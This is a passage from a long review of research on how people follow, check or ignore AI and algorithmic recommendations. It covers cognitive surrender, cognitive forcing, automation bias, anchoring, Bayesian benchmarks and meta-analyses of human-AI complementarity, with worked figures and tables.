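| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The checking rule predicts this improvement, since payment raises *L* and feedback shows people that *p* is high. The study cannot separate the two effects, because everyone who was paid also got feedback. But even these participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5%) than when they had no chatbot (64.2%). Many of them accepted a wrong answer when they could have answered correctly on their own.

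Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from all three studies and a small online sample, a total of 1,372 people. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time and overruled it with the right answer 19.7% of the time. The remaining 7.1% of the time, they overruled it but still got the question wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, and those who enjoyed thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

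Shaw and Nave count every case where someone followed a wrong answer as surrender, and every successful correction as offloading. But a person who read the chatbot's justification carefully and found it convincing was still thinking, and we cannot tell her apart from someone who copied the answer without reading the justification using their data.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the idea of surrender outside the laboratory. It reports that students with generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge, which had not happened with calculators or search engines. It explains this difference by proposing that students can hand their reasoning to generative AI, which they could not do with the older tools. This would fit the results, but study times and test scores are only indirect evidence of how students were thinking.

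### Objections to cognitive surrender

One objection is that the chatbot was designed to be wrong half the time, far more often than people had reason to expect on questions like these. If they thought it was wrong 5% of the time, accepting its answers could easily be the right choice under the checking rule, especially in the first two studies, where a right answer earned them nothing extra. Even this chatbot helped on average. People got 71.0% of questions right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people had used it in the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, and at 95% accuracy they would have got 69% of the questions right.

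The third study is the best reply to this objection. Its paid participants could see after each question when the chatbot had misled them, and they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a more accurate source can be the best policy, and they say cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. They worry that people may not notice when they are doing it. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that a good AI system helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. This is a stricter standard than the Bayesian benchmark, under which following a program only has to help on average.

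Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, dispute the framework itself, arguing that surrender is just the deference people have always shown to confident doctors and colleagues. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would produce much the same results. None of Shaw and Nave's studies included a human adviser, so their results don't show whether this is true. Shaw says in the Wharton article that human experts differ from AI because they know one field, are not always available and show signs of doubt that prompt people to question them. These differences are reasons to expect people to defer to AI more often, but they don't clearly make that deference a different kind of thinking. However, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people picked up biases from AI more strongly than from other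 people, which suggests that a human adviser might have had less influence.

They also think the name "System 3" contradicts the idea of surrender. People surrender to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to cannot be a system of their own mind. This is an objection to the theory's vocabulary and does not affect the experimental results.

Their most important objection is that the experiments study the wrong situation. Shaw and Nave's participants had a question, chose whether to consult a chatbot and then gave an answer. But AI often influences people before they have asked anything, by ranking search results or choosing what appears in a feed. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues call this layer *System 0*, because it comes before fast and slow thinking, and they argue that it can become part of a person's mind. That last claim is controversial, but even if it is wrong,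 people can only decide whether to check a recommendation if they notice they have received one.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision. In AI-assisted decisions, its main purpose is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to act on an automated cue instead of looking for other information.

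Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs in their meal experiment. Some participants had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. The results below come from 199 people and combine the three forcing designs, whose effects did not differ significantly.

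| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, though they still caught fewer than people who had never seen its suggestions. It did not improve their results overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the gain on those should have raised the overall figure by almost five points, but it rose by only one. People must have lost most of the gain by doing slightly worse when the AI was right. Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the rearrest experiment, where some people made their own prediction first.

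The forcing designs also made the system seem more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction may choose one that makes users more likely to miss the AI's errors. The forcing designs mostly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy mental effort. People with a low need for cognition became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better at the whole task.

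Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a change in how much effort people save by not checking. Someone who has already worked out her own answer has done most of the checking, so accepting the recommendation blindly saves her little effort. But she has to work out an answer in every case, even when it isn't worthwhile. The accountant would spend $10 checking each domestic expense to save $6. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which requires a way to predict which cases those are.

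Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's biasing influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. A 2014 controlled trial by Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues, which did not involve AI, also found that forcing strategies did not reduce bias in medical diagnosis.

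*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. They may not be the best remedy, however, since *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that showing people a complete solution works better than showing them part of one.

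The kind of thinking people have to do seems to matter more than the amount of work. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Before they could judge the draft, some had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Doing both gave no further benefit. Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

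## Is following or ignoring a recommendation a bias?

When people accept fewer wrong recommendations after being made to think first, researchers usually say that a bias has weakened. But a bias is a systematic departure from some standard of good judgement, not just a mistake, so anyone who calls a response biased should be able to say what the person ought to have done with the information she had. Some well-known findings fail this test because the participants had good reason to believe the algorithm. Others pass because participants could see evidence that the recommendation was wrong or knew roughly how often the algorithm made mistakes.

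### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s while studying pilots and the computers that monitor aircraft. They distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the automation did not report it. She makes an *error of commission* when she follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

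In their best-known experiment, published with Mark Burdick in 1999, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

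| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall results, but they missed about 41% of the events it did not signal, compared with 3% for students who had no aid. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average the students underestimated the aid, guessing that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, so overrating it does not explain their errors.

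In a second experiment, with 144 students, most remedies failed. Students made about as many errors with a co-pilot as they did alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, nor did telling students in training that they must check. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed unannounced events just as often.

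### Where people direct their attention

The students who followed wrong instructions may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. The students knew how reliable each source was, for example that the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The three scenarios averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students had no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that most of the students who followed wrong instructions in the simulator had not looked at the gauges.

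The scenarios also revealed a bias toward action. In the reactor scenario, students tended to follow whichever source, the computer or the gauges, recommended an emergency shutdown. Automated aids usually recommend action, so some apparent deference to computers may be a preference for acting.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed the idea about attention in a 2010 review that linked automation bias to *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. They argued that the two overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling.

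In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer, manage fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it varied. People who only supervised the monitor caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having competing tasks and on having had little reason to watch the machine.

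Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and simple instructions do not remove them. A companion study to Skitka's second experiment also found automation bias among pilots who flew in pairs. Directing people's eyes to contradictory information may not be enough either, because some people look at it without taking it in. For example, a radiologist can have the scan open next to the program's finding and not notice that they disagree.

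### Recommendations before and after a first judgement

*Anchoring* means starting from a number or an answer and adjusting too little. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. When people receive a recommendation, anchoring would keep them too close to the algorithm's answer, while confirmation bias would keep them too close to their own.

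*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines anchoring and confirmation bias with exponents like those in Grether's rule. A person is anchored if her exponent for the AI's output is above 1, and has confirmation bias if her exponent for her prior belief is above 1. By this definition, neither the radiologists nor the fact-checkers described earlier were anchored to the AI, since both groups' exponents for its output were below 1.

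Most experiments change the order in which people see things rather than estimate exponents. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) did this with trainee teachers in China. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a quiet pupil takes notes and finishes her work, but the AI infers from her silence that she is not engaged.

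| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason, misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason, correct recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation before judging were 16 points less accurate than those who judged first, as anchoring would predict. However, Yan did not measure anchoring, and the trainees who judged first may have studied the scenario more carefully. The one-point difference for correct recommendations could be chance, but the experiment was too small to show that judging first doesn't lower accuracy when the AI is right.

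Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, observed something closer to confirmation bias. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings along with the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so extra time is a less plausible explanation here.

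A difference between the two orders means that at least one group was biased. Both groups had the same X-rays and AI findings, and by the rules of probability the order in which a person receives two pieces of evidence should not affect her conclusion. But the difference does not show which group was biased. The radiologists who saw the AI's findings first may have followed them too closely, or the others may have held too firmly to their own diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and the supposedly anchored group, which saw its findings first, did marginally better.

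People who have committed to an answer can still change it for good reasons. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group judged whether faces matched, then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but only 41% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Confirmation bias alone would not make people so much more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones.

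*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more likely to trust and accept an AI's advice about which patients needed which care if it matched their own judgement. This is also treated as evidence of confirmation bias, but a Bayesian would do the same. Suppose a psychologist is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and an AI in 70%, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time, but when they disagree, the AI is right only about 37% of the time. The psychologist should therefore have more confidence in the AI's advice when it matches her own judgement.

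The same problem affects a study by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the experts aligned more with the AI when its recommendation mirrored their mistakes. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect. It could do real harm, because an AI that makes the same mistake as a doctor will reassure the doctor. But the experts did not know that they were mistaken, and a second opinion that agrees with the first is normally a reason to be more confident. They were biased only if they became more confident than the AI's accuracy justified.

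### The standard for calling someone biased

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, makes this kind of objection to the experiments of Rastogi and colleagues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025). Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. To induce anchoring, the researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples on which it was. In the test for the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions. Collins points out that this cut its accuracy to 58%. The researchers took agreement with the reversed predictions as a sign of anchoring, and found that workers given 25 seconds per prediction disagreed with those predictions more often than workers given 10.

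Suppose a worker who would be right 60% of the time on her own disagrees with the AI, and their errors are independent. If the AI is 85% accurate, as the researchers told her, the odds that it is right and she is wrong are 0.85 × 0.40 to 0.15 × 0.60, a probability of about 79%, so she should usually follow it. At the AI's real accuracy of 58%, the probability is about 48%, and following it is no better than tossing a coin. Workers who followed the AI may therefore have made no mistake except believing the accuracy figure they were given.

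In a second experiment, the workers again heard that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right about 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers, which the researchers took as evidence that anchoring does harm. Collins replies that anyone who gives any weight to advice will do worse when it is wrong, and that the workers with AI also did better than unaided workers when it was right. To avoid the harm completely, they would have had to ignore advice they had good reason to trust.

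Collins is right that these experiments do not show irrationality, but they do not rule it out either, because workers may have followed the AI more than its 85% accuracy justified. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring by comparing people with a Bayesian, but agreement with wrong predictions does not measure how the two differ. Whether people are being irrational affects the remedy. If a hospital's doctors follow a bad program because the developer has exaggerated its accuracy, the hospital should correct the figure, since a course on cognitive biases would not address the problem.

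### When following the system is a good rule

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made a more general case against judging people by the Bayesian benchmark alone. He calls a simple rule *ecologically rational* if it works well in the environment where people use it. He thinks that calculating the best action makes sense when all the options and probabilities are known, but that otherwise a complicated method can do worse than a simple rule because it has to estimate too much from too little data. A favourite example is dividing one's money equally among the available investments. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods, and none was consistently better.

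"Follow the system" can be this kind of rule. Say a program is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who reviews every recommendation corrects four of its ten mistakes but overturns nine of its right answers, so she gets 85 right instead of the 90 she would have got by following the program. The rule works when the program is more accurate than the person, she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, and its accuracy stays the same. Under those conditions, what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender may be a sensible habit. It becomes a bad one if the hospital buys a new scanner that the program handles poorly, or if the doctor knows something decisive about a patient.

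Even Skitka's simulator was partly an environment of the first kind. A student who followed the aid exactly and did nothing else would have been right on 88 of the 100 events. The students with the aid averaged 88.67 and did better than students who had to watch everything themselves.

Ecological rationality can also be too easy a defence, because almost any habit would suit some imaginable environment. The defence needs evidence that the person actually works in such an environment.

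### Findings that survive the objection

Skitka's students could have done better than the rule. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right, and both were on the screen when the aid gave a wrong instruction. Nobody had misled them about the aid, and they overestimated how often it made mistakes. They could have treated each of its announcements as a prompt to check the gauges and the map before pressing a button.

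The remaining defence is that checking took too much attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because someone who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the wrong instrument. She is complacent only if she checks less often than she should. Skitka did not calculate how often that was. But if the students had skipped the gauges to concentrate on the joystick task, those with the aid would probably have done better at it, and they did not do significantly better. The errors of commission are therefore fairly good evidence of bias, while the errors of omission are easier to explain as a reasonable division of attention.

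*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment that removes most of these doubts. Its 175 students had no competing task. After passing a practice test, they classified 60 images of tissue by a simple rule, whether most cells were dark or light. An AI's recommendation appeared above each image. It was wrong on ten images, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, so the stated figures slightly understated the AI's accuracy.

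Students misclassified 13% of the images on which the AI was wrong if they had read "20% wrong", 20% if they had read "80% correct", and 29% if they had read nothing. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. When the students later worked without the AI, they misclassified only 3% to 5% of the mirror images, which had 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. If someone who is right about 95% of such images disagrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI has only about a 17% chance of being right. The students should therefore nearly always have relied on their own judgment. In a third experiment, people who had read a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes with the AI than people who worked without it.

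People who had worked with a biased AI also kept making its characteristic mistake after it stopped giving recommendations. Vicente and Matute found this in three earlier experiments, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. The participants no longer had any advice to defer to, and they still knew the rule for classifying the images.

Ignoring a recommendation can be a bias by the same standard. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model make errors were usually less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen themselves make errors that were mostly larger. Nobody had deceived them about the model's accuracy, and choosing it would have saved them effort.

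## Do people with algorithms decide better than either alone?

Skitka's students with the computer aid scored slightly higher than the students without it, and slightly higher than they would have by following it exactly. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an algorithm together decide better than either would alone. On average, people decide better with an algorithm's help than without it, but worse than the better of the two would alone. Complementarity is a common argument for letting a person make the final decision, but it is not the usual result.

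### What complementarity requires

An algorithm can help a person a great deal without complementarity, because the two together may still do worse than the algorithm alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) set out the arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions. The algorithm's accuracy is the share of cases in which the person rightly follows it plus the share in which she wrongly overrides it. The accuracy of the final decisions is the share in which she rightly follows it plus the share in which she rightly overrides it. She therefore improves on the algorithm only if she overrides more wrong answers than right ones. The doctor in the earlier example caught 40% of the algorithm's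 errors but still lowered accuracy, because she corrected four mistakes and overturned nine right answers.

Accuracy can also rise without people getting better at judging when to follow the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people decide at random when to follow it, giving the opposite answer when they don't. If they follow it half the time, they get 50 right on average, and if they follow it 90% of the time, they get 66 right. A new screen design could produce this 16-point gain, and look like a success, just by making people more compliant. Even if they always followed the algorithm, they would get only 70 right.

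### The average across experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. The effect size *g* is the *d* used earlier, corrected for small samples.

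Compared with people alone, the combinations did much better (*g* = 0.64). Compared with the better of the two alone, they did somewhat worse (*g* = −0.23). This second comparison varied with the kind of task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | 0.19 |
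| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the figure for decisions. Whether the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

A second task in the hotel review experiment shows how much it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. People classified pictures of birds with the same kind of AI assistance, again from an AI that was 73% accurate. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the next part of this section gives a simpler explanation.

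The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combinations did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some extracted results may be wrong, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to reverse the finding.

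Reviews of health care report similar results. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits, but the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured performance on short tasks rather than patient outcomes.

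### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory is another way to separate the two causes that Guo and colleagues distinguished: following an algorithm too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s for tasks such as noticing a faint blip on a radar screen. An operator who reports every flicker will catch all the aircraft but also raise many false alarms.

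Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation that contradicts a person's own answer seems more or less plausible to her. Right recommendations seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some wrong ones look better than some right ones. She accepts a recommendation if its plausibility exceeds a cut-off. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations she accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

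*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). *d*′ measures discrimination, and is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. *c* measures her general reluctance to accept. It is positive for someone who tends to refuse and negative for someone who tends to agree. Either number can change without the other.

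Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this model to analyse ten sets of data with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. (For four of the ten datasets, the researchers had to estimate these rates by comparing people who saw the AI's answers with others who did not.)

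These people rejected 80% of the bad advice, but they also rejected most of the good advice, so the 80% alone does not show good judgement. By the formulas above, the pooled rates give a *d*′ of about 0.43, which is low, and a *c* of about 0.63, which indicates a marked reluctance to accept advice.

In every 100 cases, the AI's answer differed from the person's in 34, and the AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13. People got 34% of the 21 right and 80% of the 13, or about 17.5 of the 34. They would have got 13 right if they had never followed the AI and 21 if they had always followed it, about 3.5 more than they did. The last four rows of this table are calculations from the model, not experimental results.

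| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Disputed cases right, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 13 |
| People in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 21 |
| Same discrimination, best cut-off | 91% | 82% | 21.5 |
| Better discrimination (*d*′ = 1.5), same reluctance | 55% | 8% | 23.4 |
| Better discrimination (*d*′ = 1.5), best cut-off | 86% | 33% | 26.7 |

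If people got no better at telling right advice from wrong but chose the best possible cut-off for accepting it, they would accept nearly everything and gain only half a case over accepting everything. Persuading them to accept more would still help, because it would move them towards the 21 they would score by accepting everything. To get well beyond 21, they would have to become better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

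The disputed cases also explain the general pattern in the meta-analyses. In the 66 of every 100 cases that were undisputed, the person and the AI were both right in about 56 and both wrong in about 10. When the disputed cases are included, people alone were right in roughly 69 of every 100 cases, people with advice in 73.5 and the AI alone in 77.

Suppose instead that the person was better than the AI, which was right in only 13 of the disputed cases and wrong in 21. If people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would get about 21.2 of the 34 right, slightly more than the 21 they would get by never yielding. Their reluctance to yield, which greatly reduces accuracy when the AI is better, would therefore do almost no harm here. This is the simpler explanation for the results in the table of experiments, because the combinations could do well where people are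 better than the AI even if those people are no better at judging advice. It would not explain a gain as large as the nine points in the bird experiment, where people could probably tell when the AI was wrong.

### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's answer from people, who then need to be good only at the task itself, not at judging advice. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

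The method did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its answer as advice. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. The method therefore does better than advice when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, and it did better overall because the AI was usually right.

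When the ten datasets are pooled, the tie-breaker is right in 71% of 21 cases and 47% of another 13, or 21 of the 34 in total. Always following the AI would also get 21 right. On these figures, an organisation that used the method would pay for a second opinion and end up about as accurate as if it had let the AI decide, although every decision would have the independent support of at least one person.

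The researchers found that 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second opinion to break the tie, which adds substantial work. They suggest giving this role to the best people, such as senior doctors, who would then see only the disputed cases. People of every skill level did better with a strong tie-breaker than with advice, but worse with a weak tie-breaker than with advice.

If everybody's errors are independent, a person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, the method is right with probability

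*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. In a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, the formula gives 95%. The real figure is lower because the errors are not independent, but people this accurate make good tie-breakers. In a set of hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the formula gives only 69%. Following the AI alone would be far better there, because the tie-breaker is right only about half the time.

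Berger and colleagues also compared their method with advice that came with an explanation. Out of 16 comparisons, the method did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three, which again all involved hotel reviews. But the count of 11 overstates the method's advantage. In three of those comparisons, people saw only highlighted words, a heat map or similar reviews, and never the AI's verdict, so they had much less to go on. In four others, the chance that the method's advantage exceeded one percentage point was only slightly better than even. The comparison with dermatologists is more convincing. Explanations did not make them more accurate than plain advice did, and the tie-breaking method beat both.

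The researchers simulated tie-breaking by pairing judgements that people had already made alone. A real tie-breaker would know that a case was disputed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess what the AI had said. The comparison also sets two people against one in the disputed cases, and does not show how well two people would do if both received advice.

### Feedback and conversation

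These results come mostly from people who had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of tasks was 30. Only ten of the papers included feedback on whether people's answers were right.

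In studies with feedback, people and algorithms together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in studies without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger among studies in which the AI gave explanations, with effects of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. One plausible reason is that people need to see some outcomes before they can learn which explanations go with wrong answers. However, the 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and no study had randomly assigned some people to receive feedback, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also not enough by itself, since the amateur fact-checkers described earlier saw the correct answer after every statement and still did no better overall than the AI.

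People may also do better if they can question the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and others while chatting with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, so people using it did better than either alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, was right only 39% of the time alone but still raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers.

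Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. These people did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. This is partly to be expected when people give weight to advice, as Collins pointed out about anchoring, but it did not happen in the conversations. One possible reason is that a person who asks follow-up questions can discover a mistake or get the model to correct it. If so, the better results may be partly due to the model having several attempts in a conversation. The two experiments also used different questions, AI systems and people, so they do not prove that conversation made the difference.

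The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with a model. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI is unrelated to their ability to solve problems alone. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what information the model had benefited more from its help, although they did no better on the questions alone.

### Shared evidence and better algorithms

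Amin and colleagues attribute the failures to correlation neglect rather than to reluctance or overconfidence. In their model, discussed earlier with the Bayesian benchmark, the doctor knows how accurate she and the algorithm are, and her only mistake is to count the evidence they share twice. The model predicts when she should decide alone, when she should have the algorithm's help and when the algorithm should decide without her.

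The doctor and the algorithm each estimate some quantity by averaging equally informative facts. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the algorithm's facts that the doctor already has. Write τ₀ for the amount of information everybody starts with, τ_H for the doctor's and τ_A for the algorithm's, where information means one divided by the variance. The expected squared errors are

doctor alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

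algorithm alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

doctor with the algorithm: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

If her evidence and the algorithm's don't overlap, the last term is zero and her error is as low as it can be. The term grows as the overlap increases, because the algorithm adds less to what she knows and she overrates what it does add.

Suppose the doctor knows 12 facts about a patient, and general knowledge counts as another 12. She knows two thirds of the facts each algorithm uses. The table gives the expected squared error for three algorithms, scaled so that the doctor's error when deciding alone is 100.

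| Facts the algorithm uses | Of these, known to the doctor | Algorithm alone | Doctor who double-counts | Doctor who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 133 | 101 | 97 |
| 12 | 8 | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| 15 | 10 | 89 | 93 | 86 |

The weakest algorithm makes the double-counting doctor's decisions slightly worse, so she should work alone. With the middle one, she does better than either would alone. The strongest also improves her decisions, but letting it decide alone would be better still. A doctor who allowed for the overlap would get the best result in every row.

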